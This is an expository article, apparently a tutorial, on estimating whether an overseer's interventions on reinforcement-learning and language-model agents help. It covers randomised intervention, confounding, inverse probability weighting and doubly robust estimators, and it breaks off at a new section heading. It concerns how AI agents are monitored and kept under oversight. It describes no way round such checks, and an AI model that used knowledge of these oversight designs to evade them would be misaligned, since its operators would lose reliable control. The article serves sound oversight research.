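# Randomised control actions for estimating the effect of interventions on reinforcement learning systems

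## Why records of ordinary interventions mislead

Reinforcement learning is a method for training software to act. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more total reward. Its policy is the rule that selects its next action based on what it has observed so far. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods by where the experience comes from. In online learning the agent tries out policies in the environment itself, and in off-policy learning it learns from data that a different policy or agent generated. An agent can be a robot, a program that plays video games or a language model that looks up and cancels orders for a shop's customers. It is still an agent after its training ends.

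Such systems often work under an overseer, a person or a second program that can intervene by blocking an action, replacing it or holding it for review. A decision point is a moment, defined in advance, at which an intervention could happen. The outcome is the later result that the operator cares about, such as whether the task succeeds or the robot crashes. It may be the agent's reward, but it doesn't have to be, and an overseer is most useful where the reward leaves out something important.

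A randomised control action is a random choice between intervening and not intervening, made with a probability that the experimenter knows and records. Statisticians call this randomised treatment assignment, the phrase used in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, and their "treatment" is the intervention here. "Control" has the engineering sense of steering a system and does not refer to the control group in a clinical trial, which goes without treatment.

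The reason to introduce randomness into oversight is that operators want to know whether their interventions help, and their existing logs are a poor guide. Comparing the failure rate where the overseer intervened with the failure rate where the overseer did not can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Each decision point has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$ if the overseer intervenes and $Y(0)$ if the overseer does not, with a failure counted as 1 and a success as 0. The effect of intervening at that point is the difference $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which is $-1$ if the intervention prevents a failure, $+1$ if it causes one, and $0$ if it changes nothing.

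The overseer can choose only one option in each case, so the log never contains the outcomes of both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also insisted that an effect is always relative to an alternative. "The effect of blocking the action" means little unless we specify whether the agent would otherwise go ahead or first ask a human.

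Holland saw two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing relevant differs between two trials apart from the intervention, as a man does when he flicks a light switch and trusts that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. In software, an engineer can restore a simulator to a saved state and run it forward twice, once with the intervention and once without. This works well if the simulator is complete and deterministic. It works much less well when the agent is dealing with a live customer or is a language model that samples its words at random, and usually nobody can test the assumption that the two runs match in every other respect.

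The other way is to estimate the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ over many points instead of the difference at a single point. This average equals the average of $Y(1)$ minus the average of $Y(0)$, and different points can supply information about each, so we don't need to observe both outcomes at any point. However, the average can hide large effects at individual points. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) invent twenty patients, of whom ten would die with a heart transplant and ten without it, so the average effect on death is zero even though the transplant would kill six of them and save six others.

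### A thousand decision points

Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 decision points, each in a separate episode (one attempt at a task). Of these points, 200 are risky and 800 are safe. Without intervention, the agent fails at 60% of the risky points and 5% of the safe ones. Intervention lowers the failure rate to 30% at risky points but raises it to 10% at safe ones, for example because the overseer interrupts work that was going well.

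The overseer is good at spotting trouble, and intervenes at 90% of the risky points and 5% of the safe ones. The log then looks like this:

| Situation | Points with intervention | Failures there | Points without | Failures there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky (200) | 180 | 54 | 20 | 12 |
| Safe (800) | 40 | 4 | 760 | 38 |
| All (1,000) | 220 | 58 | 780 | 50 |

Intervening at all 1,000 points would produce a failure rate of 14%, with 60 failures at the risky points and 80 at the safe ones. Never intervening would produce a rate of 16%, with 120 failures at the risky points and 40 at the safe ones. Intervention therefore reduces the failure rate by 2 percentage points on average. In the records, however, the agent failed at 58 of the 220 points with intervention (26.4%) and 50 of the 780 without it (6.4%), so intervention appears to increase the failure rate by 20 percentage points.

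Holland called the naive difference the prima facie causal effect, to distinguish it from the true effect, and his algebra can be used here to explain the gap between the two. Without intervention, 110 of the 220 points at which the overseer stepped in would have ended in failure, a rate of 50%. The overseer reduced that rate to 26.4%, a benefit of 23.6 percentage points. The other 780 points had a failure rate of only 6.4%, so the two groups would have differed by 43.6 percentage points without any intervention. Subtracting the benefit of 23.6 leaves the spurious difference of 20, which makes the overseer look harmful in the log even though it prevented 52 failures.

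The distortion is called confounding, and it arises when whatever prompts an intervention also affects the outcome. A more skilled overseer makes it worse. An overseer who recognises danger well tends to intervene when failure is already likely, so interventions and failures appear together in the log. If the overseer intervened at random moments instead, the effect of intervening could be estimated directly from the log.

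Medicine has known the same problem for decades as confounding by indication. Hernán and Robins give the example of aspirin, which might halve a person's risk of death even though people who take it are one and a half times as likely to die as people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to those already at risk of heart disease. A physician who withheld aspirin because of the raw figures would harm her patients. *Association Between Rehabilitation Frequency and Functional Outcomes After Burn Injury* describes a group of burn patients in which those in intensive care received the most frequent therapy and had the worst scars, because more severe burns led to both.

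Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, measured this effect by simulating intensive-care patients and a treatment that multiplied their odds of death by 0.6. When low-risk patients (the tenth percentile of risk) received the treatment 15% of the time and high-risk patients (the ninetieth) 85% of the time, the unadjusted studies gave an odds ratio of 1.6, so the treatment appeared to cause large harm. Even when the rates were 30% and 60%, the measured ratio was 1.0, so the treatment appeared to have no effect.

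### Why adjusting for risk is fragile

If the log contains a risk label for each point, the usual fix is to compare points with the same label. Among risky points, the agent failed 30% of the time with intervention and 60% without. Among safe points, it failed 10% of the time with intervention and 5% without. Weighting the two differences by the share of points in each group gives $0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 5 = -2$ percentage points, which is the correct effect.

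The adjusted estimate is correct because, in this example, risk is the only thing that affects both the overseer's decision to intervene and the chance of failure, and the log records it exactly. If the label were right for only 80% of the risky points and 80% of the safe ones, with errors scattered at random, and the overseer still saw the true situation, the same adjustment would show an apparent increase of about 16 points. The apparent increase would still be 8 points with a label that is right 95% of the time, and 1.6 points at 99%. Even a few mislabelled points bias the estimate considerably, because among points with the same label the overseer still picks out the ones that are truly risky.

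Sjoding and colleagues found much the same when they made the severity score used for adjustment less accurate in simulated studies. They measured a score's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.70, about half of the simulated studies with 1,000 patients reported statistically significant harm from a treatment that had no effect, and nearly 90% did so when doctors strongly favoured treating sicker patients. A score of 0.76 was generally good enough, but large studies with strong confounding needed 0.85 when most patients were at low risk and a few at high risk, as is also true of the thousand decision points. With 10,000 patients and a poor score, the share of studies reporting false harm rose to 100%. A larger log narrows the error bars around an estimate but does not remove the bias from confounding.

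The list of things an agent's overseer would have to record has no obvious end, because a human reviewer may react to an odd phrase in a transcript, a memory of last week's incident or a hunch. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) describe a driving program that learns from recordings of another driver. That driver brakes partly because of the tail light on the car in front, but the recordings contain speeds and positions and no tail lights. They also imagine a coach who studies when a player should shoot, without knowing that the player sometimes passes because of an injury that would have spoiled the shot.

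Adjustment therefore assumes that the record includes everything that influenced both the overseer and the outcome. This assumption is called conditional exchangeability, or "no unmeasured confounding". *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that such assumptions typically cannot be fully tested and need support from outside knowledge. That support exists when the overseer is a rule-based program whose inputs are all logged, but it is mostly missing when the overseer is a person watching a screen.

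### What a random draw changes

If a fair coin instead decides whether to intervene at each of the same 1,000 points, the groups with and without intervention each get 100 risky and 400 safe points on average. With intervention, 30 risky and 40 safe points end in failure, which is 70 of 500, or 14%. Without it, 60 risky and 20 safe points end in failure, which is 80 of 500, or 16%. Comparing the two rates shows that intervention reduces failures by 2 percentage points, and the analyst doesn't need to know which points were risky to calculate this.

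The coin works because nothing about the situation influences how it lands. Hernán and Robins compare a potential outcome to a person's genetic make-up, a fixed characteristic that exists before the draw and can't influence it. They also imagine research assistants treating the wrong half of a randomised trial. The expected result would have been the same, because chance had made the halves exchangeable. The group that goes without intervention can therefore stand in for what would have happened to the other group without it. Randomisation accounts for unrecorded factors, such as the reviewer's hunch and the tail light, as well as recorded ones.

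Randomisation removes the bias but not the noise. In a single experiment with 500 points on each side, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the experiment is too small to distinguish a reduction of 2 points from no effect. The ordinary log would look far more conclusive, even though its 20-point difference is in the wrong direction.

The probability of intervening need not be 50%, or the same at every point. A program may intervene with probability 90% at points labelled risky and 5% at points labelled safe, provided it actually draws at random with those probabilities. The labels can be inaccurate, as long as the probability depends on nothing else. Comparing outcomes with and without intervention within each label, or dividing each outcome by the known probability of the assignment it received, then recovers the average effect. The recorded information that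 determines the probability can include an overseer's wish to intervene.

Learning the effect of an intervention requires randomising the intervention itself, even if the agent already behaves at random when it explores. An agent explores when it tries actions that it does not currently rate best, in order to learn about them. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning online from its own exploration faces no hidden confounding, because it has access to the causes of its own actions. That argument concerns the effects of the agent's actions. If a robot turns left at random one time in ten, its data show what turning left does. They do not show what stopping the robot does, because an overseer still chooses when to stop it. The overseer may well be quicker to stop a robot that has just made a strange turn, and may also act on information missing from the log.

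### Four assumptions

An estimate from randomised data rests on four assumptions, and the random draw does not guarantee all of them. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states all four for experiments in which a program randomly selects language-model agents' actions for review. Below, $A$ is 1 if the draw selects an intervention and 0 otherwise, $H$ is the history recorded before the draw, and $Y$ is the outcome that actually occurred.

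Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the recorded assignment. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* expresses it as $Y = A\,Y(1) + (1-A)\,Y(0)$. It fails when "intervention" covers several different actions. Hernán and Robins point out that a patient might survive a transplant by one surgeon and die after a transplant by another, in which case "the effect of a transplant" has no single value. This problem is common in oversight. In one of the experiments by Sawarni and colleagues, the reviewer could approve the agent's proposed action, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. They defined the intervention as the assignment of a review, whatever the reviewer then did. Comparing replaced actions with all the others would have reintroduced confounding, because reviewers replace the actions that look wrong.

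Exchangeability means that, among points with the same recorded history, the assignment is independent of the potential outcomes: $(Y(0), Y(1)) \perp A \mid H$. Ordinary logs do not meet this condition, but drawing the assignment at random guarantees it.

Positivity means that every choice whose consequences one wants to estimate had some chance of occurring. If the overseer in the example had intervened at all 200 risky points, the log would not show what happens at a risky point without intervention, and no calculation could supply that information. A random design secures positivity only where the designer keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. A designer may have excellent reasons to always intervene at the most dangerous points, but the effect of intervening at those points then cannot be estimated.

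No interference means that the outcome of one unit does not depend on what other units received. Random assignment does not guarantee this, and whether it holds depends on what counts as a unit. Sawarni and colleagues treat the whole trajectory, the run of events from the start of a task to its end, as the unit. An intervention may affect everything that follows within its trajectory, and they assume only that one trajectory does not affect another. This assumption could fail if two agents edit the same database. It could also fail through what statisticians call carryover, for example if an agent that is still learning applies what it learned from an override in its next episode.

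*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* observes that properly executed randomised trials typically satisfy the standard assumptions. This is more plausible when the treatment is a pill than when it involves an overseer, who may get tired, change the criteria or be replaced by a newer model partway through the trial. Researchers therefore need to justify both consistency and no interference separately for each trial that involves an overseer.

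### What each record must hold

The assumptions determine what the experimenter has to write down at every decision point:

- The history before the draw, including the action that the agent proposed. Sawarni and colleagues freeze the proposal first and draw afterwards, so that nothing in the recorded history can be a consequence of the assignment.
- Eligibility, meaning whether the point qualified for a draw under a rule fixed in advance. The number of eligible points in a trajectory can itself depend on earlier interventions, because an agent whose action comes back corrected may go on to take more steps or fewer.
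- The assignment probability, as the number that the program actually used. It was one half throughout the experiments by Sawarni and colleagues, which makes it easy to remember. Where it varies with the history, anyone who tries to reconstruct it later is back to guessing what the overseer reacted to.
- The assignment, which is the result of the draw.
- What the overseer actually delivered. These two can differ. In one experiment a language model wrote the message that formed the intervention, and when it failed to produce one the researchers sent a scripted message and kept the original assignment in the data.
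- The outcome, for every trajectory. Sawarni and colleagues had to drop 18 of 1,236 episodes in that same experiment because the final outcome was missing. So small a loss can do little harm, but if interventions made agents crash and crashes left no outcome, the surviving records would flatter the intervention.

Comparisons should be between the groups as assigned. What the overseer delivered depends on events after the random draw, so randomisation doesn't protect a comparison based on delivery from bias. The delivery record is for checking how closely the interventions delivered matched those assigned.

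### One decision or a whole policy

When an overseer watches an agent, the agent's policy selects actions and the intervention policy determines when the overseer intervenes. The intervention policy can change while the agent stays the same. The logging policy is the intervention policy that was in use when the data were collected. The target policy is the intervention policy being evaluated, and its policy value is the average outcome if the overseer followed it throughout.

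In the example, never intervening gives a failure rate of 16% and always intervening gives 14%. The overseer's actual habits gave 108 failures in 1,000, or 10.8%. Intervening at every risky point and no safe one would give 60 failures among the risky points and 40 among the safe, or 10%. An operator who knew only the average effect of intervening, a reduction of 2 points, might conclude that oversight is hardly worthwhile, although the selective rule reduces failures by 6 points compared with never intervening. The average combines a reduction of 30 points at risky points with an increase of 5 at safe ones, and a good intervention policy makes use of that difference.

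Here policy values can be calculated from effects with simple arithmetic because each episode has a single decision point, but most agents pass through many. Sawarni and colleagues consider a customer-service agent that proposes to cancel an order. The effect of reviewing this proposal on the final result depends on whether later proposals will also be reviewed. A separate question is what would happen if every proposed cancellation were reviewed throughout each conversation. An early review may lead the agent never to propose a second cancellation, in which case there is no second review whose effect could be added. The effects of single reviews therefore do not generally add up to the value of a policy that reviews every cancellation.

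## Estimating one decision's effect from known probabilities, 1952–1994

By 1994, statisticians working on surveys and medical studies had developed most of the methods needed to estimate an intervention's effect when each episode has a single decision point. The central idea is to divide each outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it. Later refinements mostly make the estimate less noisy.

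### The difference in means

The simplest estimator compares the average outcome with intervention to the average outcome without it. Over $n$ decision points, it is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{DM}} = \frac{\sum_i A_i Y_i}{\sum_i A_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-A_i) Y_i}{\sum_i (1-A_i)}.$$

This estimator is unbiased if the program intervenes with the same probability everywhere, as it did with the fair coin in the thousand-point example. Unbiased means that the estimator's average over many repetitions of the random draw equals the true effect.

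Most operators will not want a constant probability, because they would rather intervene often where the agent is in trouble and seldom where it is doing well. Suppose the program intervenes with probability 0.8 at the 200 risky points and 0.1 at the 800 safe ones. The failure rates are the same as before, so the expected data are:

| Situation | Points with intervention | Failures there | Points without | Failures there |
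|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky (200) | 160 | 48 | 40 | 24 |
| Safe (800) | 80 | 8 | 720 | 36 |
| All (1,000) | 240 | 56 | 760 | 60 |

The agent fails at 23.3% of the points with intervention and 7.9% of those without. The difference in means is +15.4 percentage points, although intervention reduces failures by 2 percentage points. The comparison is misleading even though a random draw decided every assignment, because two thirds of the points with intervention are risky, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Unlike the ordinary log, this one contains the probabilities that produced the imbalance.

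### Weighting by the inverse probability

Survey statisticians had met the same difficulty. If a survey samples large farms more often than small ones, the plain average of the sample overstates the average farm size. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general method for sampling with unequal probabilities. Their estimate of a population total is $\sum_{k \in s} y_k/\pi_k$, where $s$ is the sample, $y_k$ is the value for unit $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the probability that the sample includes it. A unit with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten units, to make up for similar units that the sample probably missed.

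An experiment on interventions amounts to two such surveys of one population. Every decision point has a value of $Y(1)$, and the draw reveals it with probability $e(H)$, the assignment probability given the recorded history. At the remaining points it reveals $Y(0)$ instead, with probability $1-e(H)$. Weighting both samples gives

$$\hat\tau_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\frac{A_i Y_i}{e(H_i)} - \frac{(1-A_i)Y_i}{1-e(H_i)}\right].$$

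The proof that this is unbiased takes one line for each half. For the first half,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A\,Y}{e(H)} \,\middle|\, H\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,Y(1) \mid H]}{e(H)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A \mid H]\;\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid H]}{e(H)} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid H].$$

The three steps use, in order, consistency, exchangeability and the definition of the assignment probability. Positivity prevents division by zero. Averaging over histories gives the mean of $Y(1)$, and the same argument with $1-A$ and $1-e(H)$ in place of $A$ and $e(H)$ gives the mean of $Y(0)$. The proof requires no assumption about how the agent works or why some points are risky.

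In the example, the 48 failures at risky points with intervention are weighted to $48/0.8 = 60$ and the 8 at safe points to $8/0.1 = 80$, for a total of 140 in 1,000, or 14%. Without intervention, the 24 failures at risky points are weighted to $24/0.2 = 120$ and the 36 at safe points to $36/0.9 = 40$, for a total of 160 in 1,000, or 16%. The difference of −2 percentage points is the true effect.

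The same data can also give the value of an intervention policy that nobody has run. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies each outcome by the probability of the recorded choice under the target policy and divides it by the probability under the logging policy. If the target policy is deterministic, its probability is 1 where the draw agreed with it and 0 elsewhere. For "intervene only at risky points", the draw agreed at 160 risky points and 720 safe ones, and the estimate is $(48/0.8 + 36/0.9)/1000$, or 10%, which is the correct value.

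This estimate is also fairly precise. If the 1,000 points are independent and each has a one in five chance of being risky, its standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with a standard error of 3.9 points for the estimated effect of intervening everywhere rather than nowhere. The logging policy resembled the selective policy, so most of the data apply to the selective policy and the weights are small. The experiment is therefore too small to detect the average effect of −2 points, but it gives a good estimate of the policy that an operator would want to use.

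### Normalising the weights

An unbiased estimator can produce absurd estimates. In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) imagined a circus owner who wants the total weight of 50 elephants but has time to weigh only one. The owner would like to weigh Sambo, who is about average, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they give Sambo a probability of 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants a probability of 1/4900. If the draw picks Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 of his weight, or roughly one elephant. If it picks Jumbo, the largest, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible estimates average to exactly the right total, but none of them is useful to the owner.

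However, the weights may not add up to the size of the population. In the running example, the weights of the points with intervention add up to 1,000 on average, but chance could easily assign intervention to 90 safe points instead of 80. The weights would then sum to $160/0.8 + 90/0.1 = 1{,}100$. If intervention always led to failure, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate from this draw would be 110%.

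Jaroslav Hájek, commenting on Basu's essay in 1971, proposed dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of units:

$$\hat\mu_1 = \frac{\sum_i A_i Y_i/e(H_i)}{\sum_i A_i/e(H_i)}, \qquad \hat\mu_0 = \frac{\sum_i (1-A_i) Y_i/(1-e(H_i))}{\sum_i (1-A_i)/(1-e(H_i))}.$$

The estimated effect is $\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0$. With a sample of one elephant, the weights cancel and the estimate is 50 times the animal's weight, as the owner wanted. The weights also cancel when the assignment probability is constant, giving the difference in means. Normalising improves stability but introduces a slight bias (Datta and Polson, 2026, *Inverse Probability Weighting*). The bias arises because normalising makes the denominator random, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

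In the running example, normalising reduces the standard error from 3.9 points to about 3.6. The gain is small only because failures are coded as 1. Coding successes as 1 would reverse the sign of the effect without changing its size, but the Horvitz–Thompson standard error would rise to 9.3 points, because successes are common and each one adds noise from the weights. The Hájek standard error would stay at about 3.6 points, because the estimate would only change sign.

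*Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2024) lists three situations in which a standard survey textbook considers the Hájek estimator usually better: when the values vary little around their mean, when the sample size is not fixed, and when the selection probabilities are weakly or negatively correlated with the values. Oversight experiments tend to meet the last two conditions. The number of interventions is random when each decision is drawn independently, and if a program intervenes where danger is greatest, the probability of observing $Y(0)$ is low where failures without intervention are most common. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator does better when the probabilities are nearly proportional to the values, because $y_k/\pi_k$ is then almost the same for every unit.

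### The propensity score

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, called the assignment probability the propensity score. This score is the probability of treatment given the characteristics observed beforehand, $e(x) = \Pr(A=1 \mid x)$, where $x$ corresponds to the history $H$. They proved that among units with the same score, the treated and untreated groups have the same distribution of the characteristics in $x$. If assignment is exchangeable given $x$, it is also exchangeable given the score alone.

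This matters when every transcript of an agent's work differs from the others, because an analyst then cannot compare points with identical histories. If the program used only two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1, the analyst needs only two groups, one for each probability. In the running example, these groups are the risky and the safe points, so the calculation is the same as adjusting for an accurate risk label and again gives −2. In other cases, a group may mix many kinds of situation, and the effect within it is an average over them.

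Rosenbaum and Rubin wrote mainly for researchers studying treatments that were not assigned at random. They noted that the propensity score is a known function with one accepted specification in a randomised trial, but in other studies it is almost always unknown and researchers have to estimate it, for example with a regression of treatment on $x$. The score lets researchers compare groups on one number instead of many variables, but it can only balance recorded variables, so estimating it does not remove unmeasured confounding.

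### Adding an outcome model

Weighting alone does not use what the analyst can predict. Failure at a risky point is unsurprising, yet the estimator counts it in full and multiplies it by the weight. A better approach is to predict each outcome first and apply the weights only to the prediction errors.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, developed a general theory of such estimators. They studied regressions in which some explanatory variables are missing for some subjects, by design or by accident, with probabilities that researchers know or can model. They showed that the best estimator in their class has the smallest large-sample variance attainable under the assumptions. This estimator depends on features of the population that nobody knows in advance, so researchers have to approximate it.

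For a single intervention, let $r_1(H)$ and $r_0(H)$ be a model's predictions of the outcome with and without intervention. The augmented inverse probability weighted (AIPW) estimator averages the following score over all decision points:

$$D = r_1(H) - r_0(H) + \frac{A}{e(H)}\{Y - r_1(H)\} - \frac{1-A}{1-e(H)}\{Y - r_0(H)\}.$$

The first two terms are the model's estimate of the effect. The other two correct this estimate using the model's errors at points where the outcome is observed.

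With known probabilities, the correction is right on average however bad the model is. Write $m_1(H)$ for the true mean of $Y(1)$ at history $H$. By the same argument as before,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{A}{e(H)}\{Y - r_1(H)\} \,\middle|\, H\right] = m_1(H) - r_1(H),$$

and adding the prediction $r_1(H)$ leaves $m_1(H)$. The model's prediction cancels out. The other half works in the same way, so the mean of $D$ given $H$ is the true effect at that history.

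For example, suppose a model has the two labels swapped, so it predicts the safe failure rates at risky points (10% with intervention, 5% without) and the risky rates at safe points (30% and 60%). For the 200 risky points, it predicts 20 failures with intervention. At the 160 where the program intervened, it predicts 16 failures but the agent fails at 48, so the correction is $(48 - 16)/0.8 = 40$ and the total is 60, which is correct. For the 800 safe points, it predicts 240 failures with intervention. At the 80 where the program intervened, it predicts 24 failures but the agent fails at 8, so the correction is $(8 - 24)/0.1 = -160$ and the total is 80, which is also correct.

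What the bad model costs is precision. Compared with a perfect model, it adds

$$e(1-e)\left[\frac{m_1 - r_1}{e} + \frac{m_0 - r_0}{1-e}\right]^2$$

to the variance of the score at each history. A perfect model gives a standard error of 3.3 points in the example and the swapped model gives 4.3. Plain Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which is the special case of a model that always predicts zero, lies between them at 3.9. So a model that is only roughly right will usually help, and one that is badly wrong can be worse than having no model.

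The proof requires that the model was not trained on the outcome it predicts. A flexible model can partly memorise its training data, which makes its errors on those data too small to correct its predictions. Sawarni and colleagues use this estimator for the effect of reviewing a language-model agent's action. They avoid the problem with cross-fitting, in which they divide their trajectories into five parts and predict the outcomes in each part with a model fitted to the other four.

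### When nobody recorded the probabilities

If the program did not log its assignment probabilities, or a human overseer never had any, the analyst has to put an estimate $\hat e(H)$ in place of $e(H)$. The estimated mean of $Y(1)$ at a given history is then off by

$$\left(\frac{e(H)}{\hat e(H)} - 1\right)\bigl(m_1(H) - r_1(H)\bigr).$$

The bias is the product of the error in the probability and the error in the outcome model, so it is zero if either error is zero. This property is called double robustness. A doubly robust estimator is consistent (it approaches the true value as the data grow) if either the probabilities or the outcome model is right. According to Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, the augmented estimators date from 1994, but Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins first showed that they were doubly robust in 1999.

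When the probabilities are known, the first factor is zero by design, so a wrong outcome model can only reduce precision. When they are estimated, the method relies on either the probability model or the outcome model being right. Suppose the analyst in the running example had lost the probabilities and used the overall share of interventions, 0.24, at every point. Weighting alone would return the misleading +15.4. Adding the correct outcome model would restore −2, but adding the swapped one would give about +33, which is further from the truth than the raw comparison.

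Bang and Robins tested this with 1,000 simulated studies of 500 subjects each, in which the true effect was 2. These are the average errors and variances that they found:

| Estimator | Average error | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, right probability model | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Weighting, wrong probability model | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Outcome model alone, right | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Outcome model alone, wrong | −1.56 | 0.07 |
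| Doubly robust, both right | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Doubly robust, only the probabilities right | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| Doubly robust, only the outcome model right | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 0.92 | 0.15 |

With the right probabilities and a wrong outcome model, the doubly robust estimator had a higher variance than plain weighting (0.28 against 0.21). Bang and Robins thought a model that bad would be rare in practice, and recommended routine use of doubly robust estimators because a nearly right model leaves only a small bias. Their argument is sensible for researchers who have no random draw, but it is a weak reason not to log the probabilities when a program is making one.

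They also suggested comparing the estimators with one another to test the models, which is useful for randomised interventions too. If the logged probabilities are the ones the program used, the weighted and augmented estimates should differ only by chance, so a large gap between them suggests a fault in the logging. A simpler check is whether the weights in each group add up to roughly the number of decision points.

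### Why estimated probabilities can be more precise

Surprisingly, dividing by estimated probabilities can give a more precise answer than dividing by the true ones, even in an experiment where the true probabilities are known.

Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, explained this with a small example. A researcher wants the average of $Y$ in a population but sees each value only with probability one half, and also knows a characteristic $X$ that takes two values. The researcher can divide each visible value by one half, or by the share of values actually visible in its $X$ group. In large samples, the second estimator has the lowest possible variance. The variance of the first, multiplied by the sample size, is larger by $\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X)^2\bigr]$, which is zero only if the average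 of $Y$ is zero in both groups.

The estimated probability works better because it reflects how many interventions the draw actually produced, not how many it produces on average. Suppose the program, drawing with probability 0.8, intervenes at 150 of the 200 risky points instead of the expected 160, and 45 of these end in failure (30%, as expected). Dividing by the true 0.8 gives 56.25 failures, which is too few because it doesn't account for the missing interventions. Dividing by the observed share, $150/200 = 0.75$, gives 60, which is exactly right. This removes the error due to chance in the assignment and leaves only the error due to chance in the outcomes. In the running example, using observed shares for both labels reduces the standard error from 3.9 points to 3.3, as much as a perfect outcome model does.

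Hirano and colleagues attribute the gain to using information that would otherwise be ignored. Someone who divides by 0.8 does not compare the 80% of risky points expected to receive an intervention with the 75% that did. Rosenbaum and Rubin had already shown that scores estimated from the observed shares balance the groups in the sample, whereas the true score balances them only on average.

The result requires that the estimated probabilities come from a model that can represent the true ones, and that they be based on everything that determined the draw. The second condition fails for an overseer whose reasons are missing from the log. Counting shares also works only if there are a few kinds of history with many points in each. Where nearly every history is unique, the observed share is 0 or 1 almost everywhere, as Rosenbaum and Rubin pointed out, so the probabilities have to be modelled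 in some way. For experiments with known probabilities, Hirano and colleagues suggest starting from the true probability and adjusting it to fit the data. An augmented estimator with the true probabilities gets much the same benefit and stays unbiased, so it is probably the safer choice when the histories are long transcripts.

### Small probabilities and truncated weights

Every estimator that divides by a probability becomes less precise when the probability is small. If the program intervenes at safe points with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, it will intervene at about eight of the 800, each with a weight of 100, and the standard error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate rises from 3.9 to 9.3 points. At 0.001, the standard error is about 28 points, and 45% of experiments would have no intervention at any safe point. Even a perfect outcome model only reduces the standard error at 0.01 from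 9.3 to 8.7 points, because it cannot predict which of the eight points will end in failure.

Douglas and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which a recommender system picked one of 10,000 items uniformly at random and its log was used to evaluate a policy that picks from the best ten. With 1,000 records, the estimated success rate was often exactly zero or one. A random pick falls among the best ten once in a thousand times, so a log of this size contains about one relevant record, with a weight of 1,000. The estimate therefore equals the number of successes among the relevant records.

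A common remedy is to truncate the weights by setting a maximum, so that any larger weight is reduced to it. This reduces the variance but introduces a bias, since the points with reduced weights no longer stand for all the points like them. For the design with probabilities 0.8 and 0.01, where the true effect is −2 points, the trade looks like this (in percentage points, with total error as the square root of bias squared plus variance):

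| Maximum weight | Bias | Standard error, 1,000 points | Total error, 1,000 points | Total error, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| 50 | −4.0 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 20 | −6.4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 6.5 |

With 1,000 points, a truncation limit of 50 reduces the total error by almost a third. With 10,000 points, the same limit makes the estimate worse, because the larger sample already lowers the variance while the bias remains. The limit therefore needs to rise as the data grow. Truncation also makes the ordinary confidence interval unreliable, since the interval reflects the reduced variance but does not account for the bias. With 1,000 points and a limit of 20, the interval would be centred on −8.4 and would usually either narrowly miss the true value on the high side or barely include it.

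The direction of the bias depends on the estimator. In this example, plain weighting with a limit of 20 undercounts failures after interventions at safe points, which makes intervention look better than it is. If the analyst also normalises the weights, risky points make up too much of the intervention group, and the estimated effect has the wrong sign, at about +5 points. This happens because truncation restores part of the confounding. If the limit were so low that all the weights were equal, the normalised estimate would be the raw difference in means.

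An outcome model can reduce the bias caused by truncating weights. In the augmented estimator, a truncated weight acts like a wrong assignment probability, so the bias again depends on the product of the error in the weight and the error in the model's prediction. It is small if the model predicts well at the points whose weights were reduced, but the experiment provided little data at those points, so the analyst is relying on the model there. The experiment can instead be designed to avoid such small probabilities, though this may mean intervening, or withholding an intervention, more often than the operator would like. When an agent passes through many decision points, even moderate probabilities can produce huge weights, because the weight for a whole sequence of choices is the product of the weights for each choice.

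## Effects of interventions made in sequence, 1986–2000

Most agents pass through many decision points in one episode, and an early intervention changes the situations the overseer faces later. The usual adjustments for risk then give wrong estimates, even if every choice is random with known probabilities. Statisticians developed several remedies between 1986 and 2000. Reinforcement learning researchers arrived at one of them in 2000 from a different starting point.

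### A risk factor that earlier interventions change

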